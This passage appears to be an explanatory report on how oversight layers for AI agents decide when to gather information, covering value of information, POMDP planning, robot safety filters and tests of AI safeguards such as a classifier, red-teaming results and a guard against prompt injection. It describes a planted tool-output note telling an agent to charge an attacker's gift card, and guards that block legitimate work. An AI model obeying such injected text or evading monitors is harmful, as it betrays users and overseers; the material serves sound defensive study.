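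If the loss is 1,000, allowing the deletion makes sense only if p is below 1/1,001. The 95 percent check can't lower p that far from 0.05, so the layer will block the deletion whatever the check reports, and the check is worth nothing. Higher stakes therefore don't always justify more questions. They make a question more valuable if the layer would otherwise allow the action, but they make an unreliable answer less valuable if the layer would otherwise block it, because the answer then has to be more convincing to change the decision.

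Utilities are hard to estimate, but the choice often doesn't depend on their exact values. Allenbrand recommends reporting the range over which a strategy remains the best one. If p = 0.05 and checking reduces utility by 0.1, a perfect check on the folder is worthwhile for any loss above 2, and the 95 percent check is worthwhile for losses between about 3 and 321. The estimate that Jonas's measurements are worth 100 times the disk space therefore doesn't have to be exact.

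### Why free information cannot lower expected value

Good's theorem holds because the action that is best now will still be available after the answer. If the layer ignored the answer and took that action anyway, its expected value would still be V(b). Choosing the best action for each answer can only match or improve on this, so VoI is never negative.

The same result follows from the shape of V. With two possible states, each action's expected value is a straight line in p. For the folder, the line is 1 − 101p for deletion and 0 for blocking. V is the higher of the two at each p, so it slopes down to zero at p = 1/101 and is flat from there on. A maximum of straight lines is always convex, so a segment joining any two points on its graph never passes below the graph.

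The possible new beliefs also have to average out to the old one. In the example with the 95 percent check, p falls to about 0.003 with probability 0.905 or rises to 0.5 with probability 0.095, and the weighted average is 0.05. The expected value after the check is therefore the height, at p = 0.05, of the line segment joining V at 0.003 and V at 0.5. The VoI is the difference between that height, 0.65, and V at 0.05, which is 0.

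With more than two states, the lines become planes or their higher-dimensional equivalents, but their maximum is still convex. Jensen's inequality then implies that the average of V over the new beliefs is at least V at their average. In symbols, Σ P(y) × V(b_y) ≥ V(b), so VoI(q) ≥ 0.

The two sides are equal if one action is best after every possible answer. A question has positive value only if some answer would change the decision for the better.

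The theorem depends on several assumptions. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, stress that "free" rules out costs of every kind, including time and missed opportunities. The question must also leave the state of the world and the available actions unchanged. Skyrms illustrates this with a film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, says he checked it by lighting it. Good's proof also assumes that the decision-maker updates its belief correctly and then chooses the best action. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, adds cases in which knowing the answer changes what an action is worth, such as learning the ending of a crime novel before deciding whether to read it. The proof considers only one decision-maker, so it doesn't cover an attacker who responds to being checked.

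The guarantee also concerns the average outcome under the decision-maker's own model. Even if the calculation is correct, checking can turn out badly in a particular case, and if the model is wrong, checking can be harmful on average. Suppose the layer's model puts the check's reliability at 95 percent, but the check misses half of all needed data. At p = 0.05, the model predicts an average gain of 0.65 per check, but the layer actually loses about 1.6.

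Sometimes the evidence supports a range of probabilities instead of one. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, suggests calculating the ordinary VoI for every probability in the range and comparing the results with the cost. If p could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.30, a perfect check on the folder is worth between 0.70 and 0.98, so at a cost of 0.1 it is worth doing across the whole range. The 95 percent check is worth 0.83 at one end and nothing at the other, so the evidence doesn't settle whether to use it. Iskandar also considers a cautious decision-maker who judges each action by its worst expected value across the range. For that person, information can be worth more than its ordinary VoI at any probability in the range.

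### Why one confidence threshold does not fit every action

A common alternative is to ask whenever confidence falls below a fixed threshold. Dong and colleagues object that this ignores how bad a mistake would be. For example, wrongly deleting `old_runs` is worse than wrongly deleting a cache, a folder of temporary files that a program can rebuild. Deleting an unneeded cache gains 1, and deleting a needed one loses only 1. If the layer is 95 percent confident that each folder is unneeded, a confidence threshold treats them alike. But a perfect check is worth 0.95 for `old_runs` and only 0.05 for the cache. With 0.1 subtracted for each check, the layer should check `old_runs` but delete the cache without checking.

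Moving the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because no single threshold gives the right decision for both `old_runs` and the cache. The layer should check `old_runs` even at 99.5 percent confidence, where a perfect check is worth 0.5, but it should delete the cache without checking at 92 percent confidence, where a check is worth 0.08.

De Rooij and colleagues report thresholds for tuberculosis that vary with the stakes in the same way. The thresholds come from a study that asked clinicians what they would do for hypothetical patients with HIV. For a stable inpatient, testing made sense when the probability of tuberculosis was between 8.2 and 97 percent. For an unstable inpatient, who could die while waiting for treatment, the range was 0.08 to 23 percent. At a probability of 25 percent, a doctor following these figures would test the stable patient and treat the unstable one immediately.

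A threshold works well enough if every decision has similar stakes and the same check is always available. The VoI rule then reduces to two thresholds, such as 0.001 and 0.9 for a perfect check on the folder. But people who set thresholds by intuition may get them badly wrong. In the studies that de Rooij and colleagues reviewed, most physicians said they would treat a patient for tuberculosis only if its probability was at least 20 to 50 percent. Calculations based on the harms of the disease and its treatment put the threshold for a common form at 2 to 3 percent. One possible reason for the gap is that doctors give more weight to harm they cause than to harm they fail to prevent. A layer's designers might similarly set its thresholds too high or too low.

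### Informative questions that don't help

Another common method is to ask the question with the highest information gain, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. *How basic-level objects facilitate question-asking in a categorization task* gives the example of guessing which of 15 animals someone has in mind. Asking whether the animal can fly separates 5 animals from the other 10 and reduces the entropy by about 0.9 bits on average.

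Information gain doesn't depend on how the answer will be used. Suppose either Jonas or his colleague Petra created `old_runs`, with equal probability, and p is 0.05 in both cases. Asking who created it gains one bit but has zero VoI, because the layer will block the deletion either way. A perfect check of whether the data are needed gains only 0.29 bits, because the answer is already fairly certain, but has a VoI of 0.95. A layer that maximized information gain would ask about the creator. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also object that the measure can favor questions irrelevant to the task.

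Even if we count only information about whether the data are needed, we can still favor the wrong question. Suppose the probability p that they are needed is 0.5, and a test that guesses from file names and dates is right 90 percent of the time. The test moves p to either 0.1 or 0.9, a gain of 0.53 bits about whether the data are needed. But the test is worth nothing, because both values are far above 1/101 and the layer blocks either way.

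Suppose, by comparison, that a search for an exact copy finds one for 40 percent of unneeded folders and never for needed ones. It gains only 0.24 bits, less than half as much, because it usually finds nothing. But one time in five it proves that the deletion is safe, so it is worth 0.2.

VoI and information gain agree for some tasks. *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers someone who reports probabilities and is paid according to the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Their expected earnings rise in proportion to the information gained, so VoI is information gain times a price per bit. For someone who has to estimate a number and is penalized for the squared error, Jackson and colleagues show that VoI is the expected reduction in variance. Information gain is therefore a sensible measure when the goal is an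 accurate belief, but an oversight layer has to choose an action, and some of its mistakes do much more harm than others.

Information gain does have one advantage over this one-step calculation of VoI, in that it gives credit to a question that is useful only as preparation for another. After the 90 percent test reports "not needed", p is 0.1, which is low enough for the 95 percent check to clear the folder. Neither could clear it alone from p = 0.5. If their errors are independent, the two together are worth about 0.18. At 0.1 each, they cost 0.15 on average, because the layer runs the second only if the first reports "not needed". The one-step rule rejects both, so a layer that uses it will miss some sequences of checks that are worth running.

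## How can information gathering be planned over several steps?

To find the sequences of checks that the one-step rule misses, a planner has to consider what it could do after each possible result, including checking again. The standard model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Karl Johan Åström described the general framework in 1965, and *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) connected it to research on planning in AI.

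A POMDP has a set of states, a set of actions and a set of observations. It also needs numbers that link them:

- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, with costs as negative rewards.
- O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′.

The decision-maker never sees the state directly, so it keeps a belief b. After taking action a and observing o, it uses Bayes' rule to calculate a new belief b′:

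b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × [Σ T(s, a, s′) × b(s)] / P(o), summing over all states s.

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, before the observation is taken into account. Multiplying by O then gives more weight to the states that make the observation likely. Dividing by P(o), the overall probability of that observation, makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in a corridor of four squares. The robot recognizes the third square, which is its goal, but the other three look identical. It is equally likely to start in any of those three. It tries to move east, which works nine times out of ten and otherwise sends it west. If it doesn't see the goal afterward, the probabilities for the first, second and fourth squares become 10, 45 and 45 percent. After another move east without seeing the goal, the fourth square has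 a probability of 74 percent. Each failure to see the goal is evidence about the robot's location, even though the robot is only trying to reach the goal.

A POMDP therefore puts acting and looking in a single set of actions, any of which can change the state, produce information or do both. For `old_runs`, that set would include deleting the folder, comparing it with the backup server and asking Jonas. Kaelbling and colleagues compare the planner's calculation to value of information, "only more complex", because the planner weighs what an action would reveal against its reward and its effect on the world.

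### The tiger problem

Their best-known example has two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. The player gains 10 points for opening the safe door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's door. Listening loses 1 point and indicates the correct side 85 percent of the time. In the original, the player can't leave, and the game restarts after each door is opened. In a version closer to an oversight decision, the player can walk away for 0 points, and the game ends when a door is opened.

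If p is the probability that a door is safe, opening it is worth 10p − 100(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above about 91 percent. Without listening, p is 50 percent and opening a door is worth −45. After listening once, p is 85 percent for the better door, and opening it is worth −6.5. The player should walk away whichever side the sound came from, so listening once lowers the payoff by 1 without changing the decision. A player following a one-step rule would therefore leave immediately.

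Now suppose the player plans to listen twice and open a door only if both sounds come from the same side. The sounds agree 74.5 percent of the time, and the other door is then about 97 percent likely to be safe. Opening it is worth 6.68 on average. If the sounds disagree, each door is again 50 percent likely to be safe, and the player walks away. The plan is worth 0.745 × 6.68, or about 4.98, so after paying a total of 2 for listening, the player gains 2.98 on average.

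The one-step rule would approve a second listen if the first had already happened. At 85 percent confidence, another listen is worth 4.98, which exceeds the penalty of 1 for listening. But a player who follows the rule never reaches 85 percent, because the rule rejects the first listen. A layer that judges each question separately, as in the method of Dong and colleagues, can make the same mistake.

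A multi-step planner avoids this by working backward. Let V₀(b) be the value of the best final choice at belief b, whether that is opening a door or leaving. If the player can still listen up to n times, the value is

Vₙ(b) = max { V₀(b), −1 + Σ P(o) × Vₙ₋₁(b_o) }, summing over both possible sounds o,

where b_o is the belief after hearing o. At 85 percent, V₀ is 0 but V₁ is 3.98, because the player can listen again. At 50 percent, V₁ is 0 and V₂ is 2.98. The one-step rule stops at V₁.

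The player doesn't have to stop after two listens either. They can continue until one side is ahead by a chosen number of sounds:

| Strategy | Chance of meeting the tiger | Average number of listens | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk away | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Listen once, then open | 15% | 1 | −7.50 |
| Listen twice, open if the sounds agree | 2.3% | 2 | 2.98 |
| Listen until one side leads by two | 3.0% | 2.7 | 3.99 |
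| Listen until one side leads by three | 0.5% | 4.2 | 5.16 |
| Listen until one side leads by four | 0.1% | 5.7 | 4.19 |

A lead of three is best here, but Kaelbling and colleagues found that a lead of two is best in the original game, because listening longer also delays the next round. If listening gives the right answer only 65 percent of the time, their player has to wait for a lead of five.

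All these figures apply only if errors are independent from one listen to the next. A layer that sends the same query to the same backup server twice will often get the same wrong answer both times. If the second sound in the tiger problem always repeated the first, the player would still be only 85 percent sure after hearing both, and would lose 6.5 on average by opening the door. A later check is useful only if it can reveal an error in the earlier one, for example by comparing the files themselves instead of rereading the server's list.

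### Why planners rely on approximations

The number of possible plans grows quickly with the number of steps. The original tiger problem has three actions and two possible sounds. A two-step plan names a first action and a response to each sound, so there are 27 two-step plans. There are 2,187 three-step plans and more than 14 million four-step plans.

Most plans are never the best choice at any belief, so algorithms can discard them. The expected value of each remaining plan is a straight line in p. The value of planning at each p is given by the highest line, which produces a convex shape like the one behind Good's theorem. The best strategy can also be simple enough to follow without calculating any probabilities. Kaelbling and colleagues' solution to the tiger problem fits into a small chart that tracks only how far one side is ahead.

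Most practical problems are larger than this. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* that finding the best policy over an unlimited horizon is undecidable in general, even with a complete model, so no algorithm can do it for every POMDP. Modern solvers usually start from the current belief, simulate a sample of possible futures and choose the action that does best in them. They repeat this after each new observation.

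A planner also needs the probabilities T and O. A robot's designers can often estimate these from the physics of its motors and sensors. Nobody has such a model of a shared server and the people who use it, which is one reason methods for language-model agents often plan only one question ahead.

Some planners directly reward reducing uncertainty, so useful observations earn credit before any final decision. *Information gathering in POMDPs using active inference* (Walraven, Sijs and Burghouts, 2025) distinguishes tasks where information is a means to a goal from those where it is the goal, such as surveillance. A common reward for the second kind is the drop in entropy. The designer can limit this reward to one variable, such as the reading of a particular gas meter, so that an inspection robot doesn't waste time on the rest of the site. Planning still matters in these tasks because the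 robot may need to bring a flashlight that provides no information until it reaches a dark room.

An oversight layer's reward for certainty needs to come second to the task. Otherwise the layer could keep investigating `old_runs` when it should already have blocked the deletion.

### From dual control to shields

Control engineers studied a similar problem before the term POMDP existed. In 1960, A. A. Feldbaum published a theory of *dual control*, in which a controller's actions both steer a system and affect what the controller learns about it. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites this work as a predecessor of its method for robots.

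Roboticists developed the idea into belief-space planning, which chooses actions by how they will change the robot's belief as well as the world. According to Vahs and colleagues, early methods assumed that the belief was a bell curve, which makes the calculations fast. But a bell curve can't represent the belief that a robot is almost certainly in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. Later methods represent such split beliefs with many sample positions, although most still plan in advance and don't revise the plan as observations arrive.

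Carr and colleagues tested an action filter, called a *shield*, for settings where the state is hidden. The shield keeps a list of every state the agent could be in, without probabilities. It allows an action only if the agent will still have some way to avoid all forbidden states and reach its goal, whatever the agent observes next. The shield's designers need to know which transitions between states are possible, but not how likely they are.

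They tested it on six simulated tasks with agents that learn by trial and error. An agent without a shield broke the safety rule in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes, while an agent with one never broke it. Removing the shield suddenly after 1,000 episodes led to 1,867 violations during learning, compared with 27 when the researchers phased it out.

In one task, the agent has to reach an exit while evading a faster robot that it can see only at close range. Instead of moving, it can scan the whole grid. At one point, the other robot could be in so many places that the shield forbids moving south or east, and the agent scans. The scan narrows down the possible states, so the shield may then allow moves it had blocked. The agent chose to scan, though, and the shield only permitted it. An agent that picked randomly among the allowed actions reached the exit in only 8 percent of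 attempts.

A shield of this kind would never let anyone open a door in the tiger problem. Any sound can be misleading, so the tiger could still be behind either door no matter how often the player listens, and the only action left is to walk away. Similarly, an oversight layer that has imperfect checks but requires certainty will never approve a risky action, however much evidence it gathers. The two robot designs below accept a small probability of error instead.

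### Separate layers for the goal, information and safety

Vahs and colleagues argue that a single planner has trouble combining information gathering with safety because the two work on different time scales. A robot has to react to danger many times a second, but a search for information may take many seconds to yield anything useful. Short planning steps let the robot react quickly but keep it from looking far ahead, while longer steps make it react too slowly. The paper's design therefore has three layers. The first steers toward the goal as if the robot's average estimate of its position were correct. The second changes this course so that the robot will find out where it is, and the third corrects any movement that is too dangerous.

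The robot's belief consists of thousands of guesses, called particles, about its position. Each particle moves as the robot would, with its own random errors. When a sensor reading arrives, the robot drops particles that fit the reading poorly and copies those that fit it well.

To decide whether the robot knows its position well enough, they use *conformal prediction*, a method that turns a sample into a bound with a known error rate. Suppose there are 99 particles, and the true position behaves like one more draw from the same distribution. If we sort all 100 by their distance from the average position, the true one is equally likely to have any rank, so there is at least a 95 percent chance that it is no farther from the average than the 95th-closest particle. A circle of that radius around the average measures the robot's uncertainty, whatever the shape of its belief.

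The bound depends on the particles being independent draws from the correct belief, which is strictly true only as their number approaches infinity. It also doesn't correct for errors in the model, so if the robot's sensor fails more often than in the model, the circle may be in the wrong place.

**Gathering information.** The layer that looks for information uses a *Lyapunov function*, a tool from control theory. It assigns a number to how far a system is from where it should be, like the height of a ball above the bottom of a bowl. If a controller can keep making the number fall, the system will get there. Here the number W depends on the belief, and it has to meet these conditions:

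- W(b) is zero or less when the circle is small enough, and positive otherwise.
- Whenever W(b) is positive, some movement makes its expected value after the next measurement at most c × W(b), where c is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

A stricter version requires W to fall by at least a fixed amount η at each measurement, or to zero if it is already below η. The expected number of measurements is then at most W/η, rounded up.

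Nobody could write such a function by hand for thousands of particles, so Vahs and colleagues trained it with reinforcement learning in simulation. Until the robot has found its position, it loses one point per step plus a penalty that grows with the size of the circle. Reinforcement learning estimates the total future reward from each belief, and W is the negative of that estimate.

This lets the layer look several steps ahead without searching through plans while the robot moves. For example, a robot in the middle of an empty room might be able to find its position only by touching a wall. It learns little at first as it moves toward the wall, and its uncertainty may even grow. A rule that maximized the immediate reduction in uncertainty might never send it there, just as the one-step rule never chooses the first listen in the tiger problem. Vahs and colleagues note that earlier one-step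 methods could get stuck for this reason. W, however, falls as the robot approaches the wall, because it accounts for the information the robot will gain there.

At each measurement, the layer considers the movements that make W fall fast enough and picks the one closest to the direct route. Lowering η lets the robot put off gathering information until it is convenient. In a simulation where the robot located itself by bumping into walls, it traveled an average of 7.2 meters when η was 2. When η was 0.4, it traveled 4.2 meters because it could use a wall on the way to the goal, but it stayed safe in 88 percent of runs, down from 97 percent. When η was 0.1, it reached the goal in only 82 percent of runs, compared with 96 percent when η was 2. The 0.1 setting allowed the robot about 800 measurements to find its position, but each run had time for only 50.

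**Staying safe.** The safety layer uses a *barrier function*, which limits how fast a system can approach a forbidden area and tightens that limit as the system gets closer. Since the robot's position is uncertain, the layer applies this limit to the particles. It sets aside those that have come closest to the forbidden area since the last measurement, for example the worst 1 percent, and makes the smallest change to the proposed movement that keeps all the others safe. By conformal prediction, the real robot then has at least a 99 percent chance of staying out of the forbidden area until the next measurement, if the layer can always find such a movement.

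This guarantee weakens over time. If each interval is 99 percent safe, the bound for 50 intervals is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent. In the bumping task, Vahs and colleagues lowered the figure to 90 percent per interval because otherwise the robot wouldn't move at all. That reduces the bound for 50 measurements to about 0.5 percent. The robot stayed safe in up to 97 percent of runs, so the evidence for its safety comes much more from the simulations than from the theorem.

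### How the layers performed

Vahs and colleagues compared their design with CPOMCPOW and CPFT-DPW, two POMDP solvers that search a tree of simulated futures and include safety constraints. They ran each method 100 times on two tasks. In the first task, the robot moves along a line and gets its best position readings at the edge of the forbidden area. In the second, it moves in a plane and measures only its distance from an antenna, so a single reading fits every position on a circle around the antenna. A run succeeds if the robot reaches its goal and stays safe throughout. The solvers' results below are for planning steps of 0.1 seconds.

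| Method | Line: stayed safe | Line: succeeded | Antenna: stayed safe | Antenna: succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPOMCPOW | 86% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| CPFT-DPW | 79% | 56% | 99% | 0% |
| Goal layer only | 100% | 51% | 37% | 33% |
| Goal and safety layers | 100% | 51% | 98% | 5% |
| Goal and information layers | 3% | 3% | 41% | 40% |
| All three layers | 100% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

On the antenna task, the safety layer without the information layer behaved much like an action filter. It kept the robot safe, but the robot was usually too uncertain to find a safe route and got stuck. Adding the information layer raised the success rate from 5 to 95 percent.

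The results on the line show that looking for information without a safety check can be dangerous. The best place to take a reading was beside the forbidden area, and without the safety layer, the robot entered that area in 97 percent of runs. An oversight layer whose probes can change the environment needs to vet those probes as carefully as the agent's own actions.

The solvers' results also fit the argument about time scales. With one-second steps, CPFT-DPW reached the goal on the line in 90 percent of runs but stayed safe in only 35 percent. With steps of 0.1 seconds, it reached the goal in 66 percent and stayed safe in 79 percent.

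However, the comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of separate layers. The layered robot had trained in each environment beforehand, while the solvers planned as they went. The solvers also optimized a somewhat different objective, with a reward for being near the goal and a penalty based on distance from the forbidden area. A solver that used the same trained estimate W might do much better.

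The layers can also work against each other. In one simulated run, the robot bumped into a wall and was left with two likely positions. The goal layer steered it northeast, but the safety layer blocked the move because many particles would have crossed the forbidden area, so the robot stayed where it was until time ran out. Vahs and colleagues solved this by monitoring W. If W hasn't fallen for more than a second, the robot temporarily ignores the goal and moves in whichever direction lowers W fastest. This worked in their example, though they don't prove that it always will. Similarly, a software layer that keeps blocking an agent without changing its own belief could look for more information instead of waiting for another proposal.

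They also tested the design on a real platform that floats on air bearings to imitate weightlessness. It had to reach a repair station through a narrow passage, using 8,000 particles and a sensor that detected collisions. It first bumped into the top wall to find its vertical position, then went through the passage and bumped into the wall again before reaching the station. The information layer ran 10 times a second and the safety layer 50 times. The platform also relied on an external motion-capture system, which supplied a deliberately noisy estimate of its speed.

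### A filter that anticipates what it will learn

A filter can also benefit from future information without a layer that looks for it. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, studies a car approaching a person crossing the road. The car doesn't know whether the person is walking or riding a Segway. In the simulation, a pedestrian can move up or down the road at up to 2 meters per second, while a Segway rider can only move down the road, at up to 8 meters per second.

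A filter that sees only the physical state must always prepare for both possibilities. The belief-space filter, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2023, also keeps track of how likely each one is. If the probability of a Segway falls below 20 percent, the filter stops preparing for movements that only a Segway could make. If the probability rises again, it resumes. It decides whether a situation is safe by calculating

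V(z) = min { g(x), max over the car's actions of min over the person's actions of V(z′) }.

Here x is the physical state, z is the physical state together with the belief, and z′ is z one step later. The function g(x) measures how far the car is from an accident or the edge of the road. V(z) is therefore the smallest safety margin the car can guarantee from now on if the person makes the worst movements the filter considers possible. If the car's next action would make V too low, a fallback policy takes over.

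Because z′ includes the updated belief, the calculation accounts for what the car will learn. It can let the car continue for now if there will still be time to brake if the person turns out to be on a Segway. A filter that treats its present uncertainty as permanent would have to brake now.

Hu reports 1,000 simulated trials against an opponent trained to cause accidents. The belief-space filter kept the car safe in 94.3 percent of trials and had a task completion rate of 99.8 percent. The filter that used only the physical state scored 77.7 and 37.6 percent. The completion rates seem to include trials that ended in an accident, since they are higher than the safe completion rates that Hu and colleagues gave for what appears to be the same test in 2023. The earlier paper also tested other opponents:

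| Person crossing the road | Physical-state filter: accidents | Physical-state filter: finished safely | Belief-space filter: accidents | Belief-space filter: finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for a goal, with some randomness | 5.2% | 45.5% | 0.5% | 99.3% |
| Trained adversary, within the filter's assumptions | 22.3% | 15.4% | 5.7% | 94.1% |
| Trained adversary, free to break the assumptions | 8.1% | 15.6% | 36.4% | 63.6% |

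"Accidents" here include leaving the road. The car finished far more often with the belief-space filter in every case, but the filter's safety depended on an assumption that Hu and colleagues call the *inference hypothesis*. Under this assumption, a person will never make a movement that fits only possibilities the filter has stopped preparing for. When the adversary could violate this assumption, the belief-space filter had more than four times as many accidents as the physical-state filter.

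The physical-state filter's poor safety in the other tests probably comes more from its training than from ignoring the belief. In a simpler version that the researchers could solve almost exactly, neither filter had any accidents as long as the inference hypothesis held. The belief-space filter was faster, averaging 4.7 seconds compared with 6.3 for the physical-state filter. A car that acted on whichever possibility seemed most likely took 4.5 seconds but had an accident in 11 percent of trials.

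### An opponent that hides what it is

The adversary's training rewarded it for causing accidents. Since the filter's behavior depended on its belief, the adversary learned to manipulate that belief. In one trial, it alternated between movements typical of a pedestrian and those typical of a Segway for the first 4.4 seconds. The evidence kept canceling out, so the car's belief stayed close to 50 percent and the filter had to keep preparing for both possibilities.

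The car then turned left on purpose. The adversary responded by moving up the road, which only a pedestrian could do. This ruled out a Segway, which meant the person couldn't move down the road quickly, so the car turned right and passed safely in front of them.

Of the two designs, only the one by Vahs and colleagues has a layer meant to gather information. Hu's filter mainly accounts for what the car will learn anyway as it drives. But when the car can't be safe without knowing more, the same calculation can favor a movement that forces the other person to reveal something, as the left turn did. In other situations, the calculation doesn't favor seeking information, even if the information would help the car finish its task sooner.

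Hu's main contribution in 2026 is a way to certify the filter even though its inference is imperfect. He simulated 20,000 trials from starting points that the filter classified as safe, and 438 ended in an accident. Conformal prediction turns this result into a guarantee that at least 97.34 percent of such trials will be safe, with a one in 100,000 chance that the guarantee is wrong. The car's inference failed in 338 of the 438 accidents.

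Hu therefore trained a classifier to predict, from the starting situation, whether the inference would be reliable. It rejected 4.67 percent of starting points. 20,000 new trials from the remaining ones produced 107 accidents, which raised the safety guarantee to 99.21 percent. When the classifier rejects a situation, the car can switch to a more conservative filter or hand control to a human driver.

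These guarantees apply only to the adversary used in the simulations. An adversary with a different strategy could cause more accidents, especially if it also learned to get past the classifier.

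## How can the layer check the facts itself?

Software oversight layers lack a good model of the servers they work with, so they choose their probes more crudely than Vahs and colleagues' robot does. Some look up the same few facts before every action of a certain kind. Others give a language model a set of tools and let it investigate.

### Fixed look-ups

By August 2026, Anthropic had added two look-ups to Claude Code's auto mode. One applies to commands such as `git reset --hard`, which restores a project's files to their last committed version and discards later changes. Before such a command runs, the classifier receives the project's current `git status`, which lists uncommitted changes. If there are none, a plain reset won't discard any work.

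The other look-up applies to pushes, which upload code to a shared repository, and to pull requests. Auto mode checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. Pushing confidential code to the team's private repository is routine, but pushing it to a public one is a leak. Beno had to leave cases like this out of his scores.

The type of command triggers these look-ups, so they run even when neither the agent nor the classifier is uncertain. They also take so little time and compute that they are worth running even if they seldom change a decision. But somebody has to think of each look-up in advance. For example, `git status` wouldn't help with `old_runs`, because it doesn't show whether the backup server has a copy.

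The best evidence that such context helps comes from Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026). In a pilot, Apollo inserted failures of varying severity into real coding sessions and also used existing benchmarks. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks with recommendations. Anthropic then changed the classifier, mainly by giving it the repository's visibility, the state of the project in git, and rules for handling data. Apollo tested the classifier again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent, as mentioned earlier.

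The unseen attacks matter most, because Anthropic couldn't have tuned the classifier to them. Auto mode caught about half of the unseen attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught. If its miss rate on these attacks also started at 12 percent, it would have fallen to about 8 percent, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the look-ups. Anthropic made several changes at once, including data-handling rules, which are new instructions rather than new facts about the environment. It also did not publish the rate of wrongful blocks before and after the changes, so the classifier may simply have become stricter. Anthropic cautions that the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so 7 percent is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary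 use.

The classifier still doesn't receive everything the agent finds out. According to Anthropic's documentation, it assumes that a repository is private unless the repository's host and name suggest otherwise or it reads evidence that the repository is public. Because it doesn't receive command output, it can see that the agent looked up the repository's visibility but not the result. Mistaking a public repository for a private one could be dangerous, because auto mode treats a private repository as an acceptable place for confidential material. The user can prevent this mistake by stating in a message that the repository is public.

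Users can also supply facts in advance. A setup command scans the project's configuration, its remote repositories, and the hosts and storage locations that appeared in recent commands. It then drafts a description of the environment for the user to accept or discard. This works well for facts that rarely change, such as which servers belong to the company.

### Leaving the check to the reviewer

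The reviewer in Auto-review is a Codex agent and can investigate more freely. According to OpenAI, it receives the user's messages, the main agent's updates, relevant tool calls and their outputs, and the proposed action. It can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does.

This may be because the tool outputs already contain what the reviewer needs, or because the reviewer, which runs with a low reasoning setting, doesn't notice what is missing. *LHAW* found that agents in general are unreliable at noticing missing information. Trębacz and colleagues' recall figures don't separate reviews that included a check from those that didn't, so they don't show how much the checks help.

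Better evidence comes from a different reviewer, which examines proposed code changes. OpenAI found that letting it search the whole repository and run code improved both its recall (the share of real problems it catches) and its precision (the share of its warnings that are correct). Changing the warning threshold usually improves one but worsens the other. A code reviewer has an easier job than an oversight layer, though, because it can spend longer checking a finished change while the agent moves on.

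### Requiring evidence by rule

A layer can also block an action until it has particular facts, so nobody has to notice that one is missing. *LEANGUARD*, published in November 2026, describes such a system for agents that work with databases. Its policies are programs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs about a program. A shop's policy might allow a return only if the order belongs to the customer, its status is "delivered", and the customer has confirmed the return.

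When the agent proposes a call, a program called an adapter takes a snapshot of the shop's database and works out the facts that the rules require. The agent cannot supply these facts itself. In the paper's main example, a customer wants to exchange an item. A note planted in a tool's output contains instructions to charge the price difference to an attacker's gift card and a claim that the customer has already approved. An unguarded agent follows the note. With the guard in place, the adapter finds neither that card on the customer's account nor a recorded confirmation, so the system denies the call. The agent then asks the customer, and its corrected call goes through.

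If a required fact is missing or malformed, the system denies the call. Some rules also require earlier steps, such as reading an order's status before changing it. A proof guarantees that the program allows a call only when the written policy does, but not that the policy is sensible or that the adapter reports the database correctly.

The researchers tested the system with five language models on 278 customer service tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. Without a guard, the agents made at least 33 forbidden changes to the database. With the guard they made none, but this follows from the design, since the test counts violations by the same rules that the guard enforces. The task success rate fell from 72.7 percent without the guard to 68.9 percent when the denial message stated only that the call hadn't run. When the message also included the failed rule and a hint, the rate was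 70.9 percent, and the difference from the unguarded rate could easily be chance.

Explaining the denial also made agents a little more likely to get the missing fact or approval. They did so and completed the action after 9.1 percent of explained denials, compared with 5.5 percent of unexplained ones. Many of the other denied actions would have been unacceptable whatever the agent looked up.

In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler rule that sends the agent back to do a look-up it skipped, such as checking for conflicts before creating a calendar event. Skipping a required tool call accounted for 52 to 57 percent of stronger models' failures. Together with two other checks, the rule corrected 19.9 percent of failures and interfered with only 0.5 percent of correct behavior.

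Requiring evidence can also block a lot of legitimate work. In a second test of *LEANGUARD*, on a prompt injection benchmark called DTap, the guard reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9 to 5.9 percent. But success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1 to 12.5 percent, mainly because the researchers had allowed the agents to read records but not change them. The telecom tasks are a fairer test because the harmless ones rarely needed changes. On those tasks, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 percent, while success on harmless tasks stayed at about 75 percent.

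A more basic limitation is that the system must be able to determine what a call will do. It stopped 5,792 calls in DTap because it couldn't, and almost half of these were general shell commands. Coding agents do much of their work with such commands, and nobody can write a rule for every fact that might matter to each one.

### Investigating what an agent did

Agents that operate a desktop with mouse and keyboard present the same difficulty. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tests a guardrail that judges such an agent's proposed actions from the user's request and the current screen, without investigating further. The guardrail can allow an action or block it with an explanation. If it blocks the action, the agent may revise its proposal twice.

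The test used 45 tasks that the agent could already complete, with hazards added to the environment. In one, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history, but the browser also contains other history that the agent should leave alone. Without the guardrail, the agent finished every task, 17 of them unsafely. With it, the agent finished 15 unsafely and failed to finish two. Safe completions stayed at 28 because the guardrail corrected one unsafe run but stopped a run that had been safe without it.

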